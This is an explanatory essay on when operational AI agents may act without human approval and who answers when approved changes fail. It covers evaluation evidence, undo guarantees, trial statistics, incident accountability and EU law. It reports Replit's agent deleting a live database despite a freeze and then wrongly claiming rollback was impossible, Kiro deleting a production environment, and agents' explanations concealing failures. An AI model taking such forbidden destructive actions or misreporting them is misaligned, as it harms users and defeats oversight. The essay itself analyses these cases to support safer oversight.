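A company may claim only what the highest rung it has tested can support. The grades don't match the ladder exactly. A sandbox is above replay on the ladder because the agent can act and see the results, but sandbox tests usually earn only an E1 because the faults are artificial. A team needs both because replay uses real incidents but doesn't let the agent act.

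A less obvious weakness of shadow mode is that it can only measure how often the agent agrees with engineers. If the agent would have restarted a server but the engineer rolled back the release, nobody learns whether the restart would have worked. For AI Operator, Google counts a mitigation as correct only if every parameter matches, including the exact program and version, so a vague suggestion to "rollback" doesn't count. Even with an exact match, the agent and the engineer could both be wrong.

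### STRATUS and the promise to undo

STRATUS, one of the two systems in the audit that could make changes without approval, has the more ambitious safety design. It consists of four agents, which detect failures, diagnose them, carry out mitigations and undo them. Only the last two can change the system. Chen and colleagues measure how bad things are with a severity score:

severity = w₁ × (alerts) + w₂ × (violations of service agreements) + w₃ × (unhealthy machines)

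The weights w₁, w₂ and w₃ are positive numbers, and a complete crash counts as infinitely severe. Before a mitigation, the agent records the state of the system. It then runs up to 20 commands and recalculates the severity. If the severity is higher than before, the undo agent restores the recorded state; otherwise, the change stays.

This guarantees that severity after any completed mitigation is no higher than when STRATUS first detected the failure. The proof goes one mitigation at a time. If severity starts at 15, a mitigation that stays in place leaves it at 15 or below, and undoing a failed one returns it to its level before that attempt. The same is true of each later mitigation, so severity can never end up above 15.

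However, severity can rise above 15 along the way. In one of Chen and colleagues' examples, the agent installs a bad version of a program, and severity climbs from 15 to 24 and then 30 before the undo. They call these intermediate states hidden because the other agents don't see them, but customers would. The score also counts only what the system monitors, so a change that corrupted customer records without raising an alert would pass.

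The guarantee has three assumptions:

- Only one agent changes the system at a time. STRATUS can enforce this among its own agents, but on a live service an engineer or another program may make a change during the mitigation.
- Undo restores the earlier state exactly. STRATUS rejects commands it can't reverse or replaces them with reversible ones, for example by moving a file to a backup instead of deleting it. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that perfect undo is difficult when a change affects an application's own data or the outside world. Restoring a server doesn't unsend an email.
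- Each mitigation has a limited number of commands, which limits how long the agent has exclusive control.

With GPT-4o, now an old model, STRATUS solved 9 of 13 mitigation problems (69.2%) on the AIOpsLab benchmark and 9 of 18 (50%) on ITBench. The next best agents solved 46.2% and 9.2%, respectively. The AIOpsLab result depended on the ability to undo actions. STRATUS solved only 2 of the 13 problems when Chen and colleagues allowed one attempt, and 3 when they allowed more attempts but no undo.

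These results all come from test systems, where a failed attempt does no harm. STRATUS retried at least five times in more than 30% of the AIOpsLab problems, and on a live service each failure could have affected customers. In eight ITBench problems, it succeeded by restarting the failing parts one by one. This worked because the tool that created the faults didn't recognise the restarted copies and so didn't break them again. Chen and colleagues warn that the same strategy may fail against a persistent fault, such as a wrong configuration. The shop's unlimited cache would also be a persistent fault.

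### Narya and fifteen months of outcomes

Microsoft's Narya has much narrower powers, and the evidence for it is far better. It predates today's AI agents and doesn't choose its own queries. Narya predicts which host machines in the Azure cloud are about to fail and acts before they do (Levy, Yao and colleagues, 2020, *Predictive and Adaptive Failure Mitigation to Avert Production Cloud VM Interruptions*). Each host runs several customers' virtual machines, which are computers simulated in software.

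Narya chooses from a short list of prepared actions. It can stop placing new virtual machines on a suspect host, move the existing ones elsewhere while they run, restart the host's operating system without losing the virtual machines' state, or do nothing. It limits how many hosts it can block at once, so a bad prediction rule can't use up a data centre's spare capacity. Engineers can also forbid particular actions for particular failures.

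Narya tests which action works best by randomly assigning hosts with the same predicted fault to different actions and counting the interruptions customers experience. Random assignment avoids the selection bias in records of past rollbacks, where engineers had chosen which incidents to roll back. It also lets Narya improve outcomes without knowing the root cause, even though about one in five of its predictions is wrong.

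Narya had been running for 15 months when Levy and colleagues reported the results. Across nine production experiments, it reduced interruptions by an average of 26% compared with Microsoft's previous fixed strategy. Levy and colleagues estimate that always choosing the best available action would have reduced them by 35%. The previous strategy was also automatic, so the experiments don't compare Narya with human approval. According to Microsoft's *Azure’s shift-left solution for preventing workload downtime*, a newer system that builds on Narya has since further reduced reboots by more than 36%.

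The experiments also show why tests outside production aren't enough. Levy and colleagues had promising offline results for restarting the operating system after a certain disk error, but when Narya tried it on 51 live hosts, it failed on all of them because they didn't meet the conditions for such a restart. Moving virtual machines off hosts with the same error looked like an obvious improvement, since 85% of affected hosts in past data had failed within a week. It made little difference at first because many hosts failed too quickly or their disks were already too damaged. The benefit, about 28% fewer interruptions, became clear only after months of testing.

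Zhao and colleagues found no other E4 result in the research they reviewed. They attribute the strength of Narya's evidence to its narrow set of actions, which helps explain why there is less evidence for agents with more authority. Broad powers are riskier to test on a live service, and they also spread the trials across more kinds of action. A company with 600 incidents a year might collect 600 trials of restarts if its agent can only restart servers, but only 20 trials of each action if the agent uses 30 kinds equally often. Even with a huge fleet of similar machines, Narya's experiments took a median of about a month to identify the best action, and the longest took 140 days.

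### How many clean trials are enough?

Suppose an agent has taken an action n times without doing harm. If each action independently has a probability h of being harmful, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − h)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the harm rate is the value of h that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − h)ⁿ = 0.05, so h = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

Statisticians call this the rule of three because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. About 300 clean trials therefore support a claim that the harm rate is below 1%, and about 3,000 support a claim that it is below 0.1%. The 20 trials in the last example support only a claim that it is below 14%. If one of 300 trials does harm, the bound rises to about 1.6%, and the team needs roughly 475 trials in total to bring it back below 1%.

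How low the harm rate must be depends on what approval achieves and what it costs. Let D be the amount a company saves by not waiting for approval, L the cost of a harmful action, and C the share of harmful proposals that its engineers would catch. Acting without approval is worthwhile on average if

D > h × C × L, which is the same as h < D / (C × L)

In the earlier example, an outage costs $1,000 a minute. If approval takes 5 minutes, D is $5,000. With a catch rate of 50%, the company needs the following records:

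| Cost of a harmful action | Highest acceptable harm rate | Clean trials needed |
|---|---|---|
| $100,000 | 10% | about 30 |
| $1 million | 1% | about 300 |
| $10 million | 0.1% | about 3,000 |

The formula leaves out the time engineers spend on reviews and the good fixes they reject, both of which favour letting the agent act. Under the formula, a company with careful reviewers also needs a longer record before it removes them, because removing them would let more bad changes through.

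To estimate how often an agent would do harm without approval, a team must count the harmful proposals that engineers rejected as well as the harmful changes that ran. If 2% of an agent's proposals are harmful and engineers block half of those, only about 1% of the changes that run do harm. A team that looks only at those changes is measuring the agent and its reviewers together, so it will underestimate the harm the agent would do alone.

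### When 300 trials are worth 30

The rule of three assumes that trials are independent, but incidents rarely are. One network fault may lead an agent to restart ten servers within a few minutes. If the diagnosis is right, all ten restarts will probably be harmless, so they provide little more evidence than one.

A common rough correction divides the number of trials by 1 + (m − 1) × r, where m is the number of trials in each group and r is the correlation between results within a group. For example, a team might have 300 clean restarts from 30 incidents, with ten in each.

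| Correlation within an incident | Equivalent independent trials | Upper bound on the harm rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300 | 1% |
| 0.5 | 55 | 5% |
| 1 | 30 | 10% |

Levy and colleagues had the same difficulty with Narya, which often flagged one host several times. If Narya had tried a different action each time, the results would have been related, because they all depended on the host's underlying condition, but the experiment counted them as separate. Narya therefore normally uses the same action each time a host has the same type of fault.

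The trials may also have taken place under the wrong conditions. If 290 of an agent's 300 clean drains took place at quiet times and 10 at peak traffic, the team can conclude only that the harm rate at peak traffic is below about 26%. The team could let the agent drain cells on its own at night and still require approval during the evening peak.

A model update weakens the record because the trials tested the old model. The new model may be better on average and still make mistakes that the old one didn't. The same applies to changes in the agent's tools. Zhao and colleagues point out that a tool can change even when the model's name stays the same. They recommend replaying representative failures after every update to the model, tools or stored knowledge. *Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems* (2026), a review of research on reliability, similarly recommends treating the agent's software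 as a dependency that can fail.

Part of an agent's track record can still count after its model is updated. A team could replay the 300 incidents with the new model and check whether it proposes the same actions with the same parameters. If it does in 295 cases, engineers can concentrate on the other five. Google tests its agents every night on a changing set of recent incidents and uses the results to decide whether a new version can go live. But a replay can't show how the new model will handle kinds of incidents that weren't replayed.

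At 20 restarts a month, a team needs 15 months to collect 300 trials and more than 12 years to collect 3,000. The team will probably change models several times before then. Limits in ordinary software, such as a cap on how many servers can restart at once, don't depend on the model, so they stay in force through every update. Most companies will have to rely on those limits to justify much of the agent's authority.

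### Granting authority and taking it back

A company should grant authority for one type of action at a time. Zhao and colleagues recommend starting with an action that is frequent, reversible and easy to test automatically. Before each increase in authority, they would have the company establish:

- which parts of the system and which time periods the agent's claims refer to
- which tools the agent can use
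- which of those tools can change the system
- how the agent expresses uncertainty or declines to answer
- how the company will confirm recovery, and what triggers a rollback
- which rung of the evaluation ladder supports the new authority

The online shop could turn this into a policy like the one below. The trial counts are illustrative and are based on the assumption that the incidents are independent.

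| Action | Before the agent may act alone | Limits that remain | When approval returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restart one payment server | 30 clean trials | One server at a time, with enough spare capacity | Two restarts in a row fail to clear the alert |
| Drain one cell | 300 clean trials, including enough at peak traffic | One drain every 30 minutes | Traffic patterns or the dependency map change |
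| Roll back the payment service | 300 clean trials after successful sandbox tests | A few servers first, and no rollback that removes a security fix | The model or the release process changes |
| Delete customer data | Never | An engineer does it under their own credentials | Does not apply |

The last column matters because waiting for harm is a slow way to discover that an agent has become less safe. Suppose an update raises the share of restarts that cause harm from 0.1% to 5%. With 20 restarts a month, there is a 36% chance that the first month passes without harm. The company should withdraw authority when something important changes, and restore it after new tests. Zhao and colleagues also suggest tracking how often engineers override the agent and how often its changes need a rollback. If unsupported actions become more common, or the system's telemetry changes, they would return the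 agent to shadow mode.

The agent's environment can change without anyone noticing. In Narya's experiments on one storage fault, doing nothing at first seemed slightly better than moving virtual machines away. In late March 2020, moving them became consistently better, and Levy and colleagues never found out why. Narya gives results less weight as they age, and after about three months they count for almost nothing. In experiments where conditions might change, it also keeps using each permitted action at least 5% to 10% of the time, so it can detect when a different one becomes best. An operational agent that has a fixed permission and doesn't keep comparing actions would get no warning of such a change.

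### Should approval be temporary?

Google treats human approval mostly as a temporary stage. It ends for a given type of incident once the agent has a sustained and statistically significant record of success. Chen and colleagues argue that human-in-the-loop approaches can hardly keep up with the scale of modern clouds.

Markus Nispel of Extreme Networks goes further in TechRadar's *Why "I approve" can become the most dangerous button in enterprise AI*. He describes an agent that finds a misconfigured network policy at 2 a.m., confirms that its fix stays within the company's rules and makes the change by itself. That confirmation is valuable but, like Google's checks, it doesn't show that the fix addresses the right fault.

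Other companies treat approval as permanent. *BackBox brings AI to network automation but keeps humans in control* (Dubie, 2026) describes a network automation product that uses AI as an adviser and leaves decisions to people. According to TechTarget, Jason Lovelace of IBM similarly wants engineers to keep using their own judgement, with AI as a partner. Nispel, Lovelace and BackBox all have products to sell, so their positions may partly reflect what those products do.

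The case for temporary approval is strongest where delay is expensive. Phillips (2026), in *From automated response to reasoning*, cites an average downtime cost of $15,000 a minute and favours agents that act alone within set boundaries, while engineers keep visibility and control. At that rate, a five-minute wait costs $75,000. If harmful actions cost $1 million each and engineers catch half of them, the acceptable harm rate rises to 15%, and about 20 clean trials would be enough. But a serious mistake in a service that loses $15,000 a minute would probably cost much more than $1 million, so the agent would need more clean trials.

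The two sides are closer in practice than they sound, since Google still requires approval for critical operations and Phillips wants checkpoints. Much of the disagreement disappears when the question is about a particular action. Approval for restarts can be temporary, because a busy company can collect enough trials and a mistake is usually easy to reverse. But no company will collect enough trials of rare and irreversible changes. For example, a company that moves its main database to a backup site three times a year would need a century to reach 300 trials.

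## Who answers when an approved change fails?

Companies will keep asking engineers to approve rare changes such as moving the main database to a backup site. If the move loses a day of orders, colleagues may say that the engineer who approved it was responsible. They may mean that the engineer did the work that caused the loss, had the power to stop it, owes the company an explanation, or should bear the blame and the cost. The table shows how these four kinds of responsibility are divided among the people and organisations around an approval gate.

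| | Part in the work | Power to stop it | What they can explain | What they can lose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's supplier | Built the agent and chose its default settings | Can block a type of action for every customer | Why the agent is prone to this kind of error | Customers, refunds and contract claims |
| Team that set the permissions | Gave the agent access to the database | Can narrow or withdraw that access | Why the agent had it | Standing within the company |
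| Reviewer | Approved this one change | Can reject it before it runs | What the request showed and why it was convincing | Reputation, and perhaps the job |
| Employer | Chose the agent, the reviewers and the time they get | Can switch off the agent or require a second reviewer | Why it thought the arrangement was safe | Customers' trust, compensation and fines |

The agent carried out the move, but it isn't in the table because it has nothing to lose. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, considers it reasonable to hold people accountable for what machines do, since holding a machine accountable does much less for justice or the public good. That still leaves four candidates, which raises what Helen Nissenbaum, whom Elish cites, calls the problem of many hands. When many people contribute to a failure, it is hard to find one who answers for it. The reviewer has the least control of the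 four but is the only one named on the approval.

### The nearest person takes the blame

Elish uses "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame when a complex system fails, despite having had little control over it. The name refers to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Blaming the nearest operator protects the technology's reputation.

One of Elish's examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A relief valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level, so the operators had to infer it from another tank, which stayed full. They thought there was too much water and shut off the backup pumps. Within two weeks, the *Los Angeles Times* blamed human error in a headline. Elish accepts that the operators made the accident worse, but she objects that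 the coverage paid too little attention to the people who designed the control room and the managers who had ignored clogged filters.

In 2009, ice blocked the speed sensors of Air France Flight 447 and the autopilot disengaged. The pilots raised the nose when they needed to lower it, and all 228 people on board died. Airbus had already begun replacing that type of sensor, but not yet on this aircraft. Elish points out that certification treats an autopilot as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over. Under that standard, the pilot was the only part of the system that could have malfunctioned. A company could likewise treat its operational agent as working correctly whenever it waits for approval, which would make every bad change the approver's mistake.

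Operators don't always get the blame when an automated system fails. In the 1980s the Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine, gave patients massive overdoses in six known accidents, and the blame fell on its manufacturer. The technicians' screens had indicated that the machine hadn't delivered the dose. Investigators had also spent months on the causes before the public heard about them, whereas Elish expects moral crumple zones mainly in the immediate aftermath of a well-publicised accident. She writes about how people assign blame, particularly in the United States, and leaves legal liability aside.

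An engineer who approves a change that later fails is more exposed to blame than the Therac-25 technicians were. The engineer saw the request and could have rejected it, so the failure looks preventable in hindsight.

### The case for a named approver

Supporters of approval can reply that if the supplier, the permissions team and the employer all share responsibility, each may assume that another has checked the change. A named approver has a reason to ask questions beforehand and can explain the decision afterwards.

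A long-standing US aviation regulation makes the pilot in command "directly responsible for" an aircraft's operation and "the final authority" over it. Elish cites the rule as evidence that responsibility stayed with pilots while control spread to software and its designers. But the rule also gives pilots authority that matches their responsibility. A company can likewise fairly hold an approver responsible if the approver is free to refuse a change, ask for more evidence and delay the decision without being punished for it.

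Both arguments apply to an engineer who must quickly judge a single plausible diagnosis. In the earlier inventory fault, the inventory service's network address was wrong, but the errors appeared in the cart service. Suppose an agent diagnoses a fault in the cart service and asks to restart it, and the company expects the engineer to answer within two minutes. The engineer opens the cart's logs, sees refused connections and approves. The restart doesn't help, and the outage lasts another 20 minutes.

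The engineer could have stopped the restart but had little reason to, because the only evidence in the request supported it. Two minutes was also little time to decide, since people in the earlier study who found errors in a web agent's work took about four. The engineer can explain the approval but not why the agent never read inventory's logs. If the incident review attributes the failure to "an incorrect approval", it makes the engineer a moral crumple zone, someone blamed for a failure they had little control over. The team that configured the investigation and the manager who set the time limit are more responsible.

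The engineer would bear more responsibility if the agent had asked to restart every cart server at once during peak traffic, because a competent engineer should see that danger in two minutes. The same would be true if the request had included the fact that inventory was receiving no traffic, or if the engineer had declined another check the agent offered. A reviewer can fairly be held responsible for approving an obviously dangerous action or missing evidence on the screen. The people who built and configured the agent are mostly responsible for evidence it never collected.

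It is fair to expect engineers never to approve a change without being satisfied that it is right, if the company accepts the resulting delays. If the company criticises engineers for every extra minute of downtime, they formally have the power to refuse but will be reluctant to use it.

Some teams already work much like this. *How We Learned to Trust an AI Agent to Triage Production Incidents* (Somarouthu, 2026) describes an alarm at 2:33 on a Sunday morning at the team that runs the servers behind Kiro, Amazon's coding agent. An agent built on Kiro wrote a diagnosis in 13 minutes and 35 seconds that narrowed the cause to a production bug or a capacity problem. The on-call engineer decided what to do next and replied in one sentence. The engineer made a real choice and could answer for it, because the diagnosis showed what was still unresolved. But the agent had also ruled out every other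 explanation, and an engineer can answer for that only after seeing how the agent did it. The account comes from the tool's makers, and 96.9% of the agent's tool calls only read data.

### Three failures and the explanations for them

Public accounts of failures involving agents rarely include the approval request, if there was one. But in three cases, a company involved has published or confirmed its own explanation. The first two involve coding agents with access to live systems. In the third, an engineer followed an AI tool's advice.

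In July 2025, Replit's coding agent deleted the live database of an app that Jason Lemkin was building for SaaStr, his community for software businesses. The database held data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies, according to Fortune (2025). Nobody approved the deletion. Lemkin had declared a freeze on changes and, by SaaStr's count, had warned the agent eleven times in capital letters. But the agent had direct access to the database, and no software enforced the freeze.

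Replit accepted most of the blame in public, so Lemkin didn't become a moral crumple zone. Its chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and said it should never have been possible. He promised a refund and a postmortem, NDTV reports. SaaStr describes the biggest problem as Replit's use of one database for both development and live data, and accepts some fault for never suspecting this. Replit began giving apps separate databases for development and live use, an arrangement its documentation now describes. It also improved its rollback system and announced a mode in which users can plan with the agent without risking their code.

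The *Financial Times* reported in February 2026 that engineers had let Kiro make changes at AWS in December 2025 and that the tool chose to "delete and recreate the environment". A system used by customers was down for 13 hours, according to *The Standard*'s summary of the report. *The Decoder* adds that Kiro had an operator's permissions and that no second person approved the change.

Amazon blames the December outage on "user error", specifically a misconfigured role, and says any developer tool or manual action could have caused the same problem. It calls the outage extremely limited, affecting only Cost Explorer, which shows customers their AWS spending, in one of 39 regions. The *Financial Times* also reported a second outage involving AI tools, but Amazon says the claim that a second event affected AWS is entirely false. After the December outage, Amazon made peer review mandatory for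 access to production systems.

Both explanations could be true. The excess permission made the deletion possible, and Kiro used it to delete the environment. An engineer with the same permission could have done the same, but might not have chosen to. Amazon employs the engineers, but it also makes Kiro, so it benefits commercially if the public blames the permissions instead of the tool. Still, its remedy addresses a real weakness, because a second reviewer might have stopped the deletion whether an engineer or Kiro proposed it.

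*Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026), citing the *Financial Times*, reports that four severe incidents hit Amazon's shopping site in one week in March 2026, including a six-hour failure that kept customers from checking out. Amazon says that only one of the recent incidents involved AI tools and that none involved AI-written code. In that incident, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon doesn't say whether this was the six-hour failure.

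This case is the closest to an approval gate, because the software gave advice and a person acted on it. Amazon nevertheless says the cause was "unrelated to AI" and that its systems let a user error have a broader impact than it should have. This partly fits Elish's pattern, since Amazon clears the tool and blames a person for following it. But Amazon also faults its own systems and doesn't name any engineer in its statement.

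The two sides disagree about the wider pattern of incidents and about what Amazon changed in response. Roytburg reports that an internal document originally listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a series of incidents, but someone deleted the reference before a meeting about the outages. Dave Treadwell, a senior vice president, wrote that Amazon would add "controlled friction" to changes in the most critical parts of the site. Fortune (2026) relays a report that senior engineers would have to approve AI-assisted changes by junior and mid-level colleagues. Amazon denies introducing new approval requirements and says it fixed the problem and updated its internal guidance.

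A senior engineer's additional approval would have helped only if that engineer knew the wiki was out of date or had time to check. Otherwise, it would only have added a second person to blame for the same bad advice.

### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, sets duties of human oversight for AI systems that it classes as high-risk. Article 14 requires providers, the companies that develop such systems, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate, an overseer must be able to:

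- understand the system's abilities and limits, and notice when it behaves abnormally
- stay aware of automation bias, which the article mentions by name
- interpret the output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse the output
- intervene in the system or stop it safely

Mitchell and colleagues object that governance frameworks list what overseers must be able to do but barely address whether a person can realistically do it at each decision. They argue that in practice the burden falls almost entirely on users, who have virtually none of the tools they need.

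Article 26 gives separate duties to deployers, the organisations that use a high-risk system. A deployer must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must follow the provider's instructions and monitor the system. If it has reason to think that using the system as instructed may create a serious risk, it must suspend use and tell the provider. It must keep the automatic logs under its control for at least six months. An employer that gave its reviewers two minutes and one diagnosis would probably struggle to show that they had the necessary support. Fines for breaking these duties can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, and the company, not the reviewer, would normally pay them.

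Most operational agents are probably outside these rules. For infrastructure, Annex III of the Act covers AI used as a safety component in managing critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. Cloud services and data centres can count as critical digital infrastructure, but the Act's recitals define a safety component narrowly, as a system that directly protects the infrastructure's physical integrity or people's health, safety and property but is not needed for the infrastructure to function. Their examples are systems that monitor water pressure and systems that control fire alarms in cloud computing centres.

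An agent that rolls back an online shop's payment service would therefore probably not be high-risk, but one that manages the fire alarms in the service's data centre probably would be. An agent that helps operate an electricity grid may or may not be high-risk, depending on whether it is intended to protect people and equipment or to run the grid efficiently.

The Act originally required the duties for these infrastructure systems to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to 2 December 2027 at the latest. A proposal has no legal effect until the EU adopts and publishes it, so a company planning around the later date should check the current consolidated text of the Act. For banks, the separate EU rule that keeps approval independent of the people who request a change applies whether or not an AI system is high-risk.

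### What a record must hold

If a record says only that an engineer approved a change at 2:11 a.m., the engineer is the obvious person to blame. To judge the decision fairly, an investigator needs to know what the engineer could have known and what the agent did before the request appeared. An invented record of the cart restart could look like this:

| Part | Entry | What it helps to settle |
|---|---|---|
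| Agent identity | Versions of the agent and its model, the procedure it followed and its permissions | Whether an update, a known defect or excess access contributed |
| Evidence shown | An exact copy of the request, with the cart logs it linked to | Whether the reviewer missed a visible warning |
| Evidence omitted | Inventory's logs, which the agent could have read but didn't | Whether the investigation was too narrow |
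| Approver | The engineer's name and role, and two other requests waiting | Whether the reviewer had the authority and attention to decide |
| Time taken | Opened at 2:10:05, approved at 2:11:50, with a limit of two minutes | Whether the employer allowed enough time |
| Outcome | Restart finished at 2:13 but connections still failed. A colleague corrected inventory's address at 2:33. | Whether the change helped, and what the cause was |

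Omitted evidence is the hardest part to record, because nobody can list everything an agent didn't look at. Software can compare the agent's queries with the finished request to find data that the agent retrieved but left out. It can also compare those queries with a map of the failing service's dependencies to find relevant data that the agent never read. In this example, the second comparison would list inventory because the cart calls it. Neither comparison can find something that no instrument measured, so an investigator has to add that later.

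Who is responsible depends on why the request omitted inventory's logs. If the agent found the logs, the fault probably lies with whoever designed the request. If the agent never read them, the investigator should look at its procedure, its permissions and the model itself.

Google requires its agents to log the signals they used, the hypotheses they considered, their reasons for choosing an action and their confidence, according to Papapanagiotou and colleagues. Google's control software also keeps its own trace of each action that ran. An investigator should give that trace more weight than the agent's reasons. Mitchell and colleagues warn that an agent's stated reasoning may not reflect what drove its actions, and that its reports can conceal failures. After the Replit deletion, the agent told Lemkin that a rollback wouldn't work, but he recovered the data. The agent's explanation that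 it deleted the data in a panic is no more reliable. The record should therefore store queries, results and commands as other software captured them, and label the agent's explanation as its own account.

If the agent uses an engineer's credentials instead of its own, the log may record that the engineer deleted a database when only the agent issued the command.

The time an engineer takes to approve a request can also be misleading. An engineer who has already spent an hour on an incident may have good reason to approve a request in ten seconds. But if a whole team approves nearly every request that quickly, including the first in each incident, the employer should look at the team's workload and time limits before blaming any one engineer.
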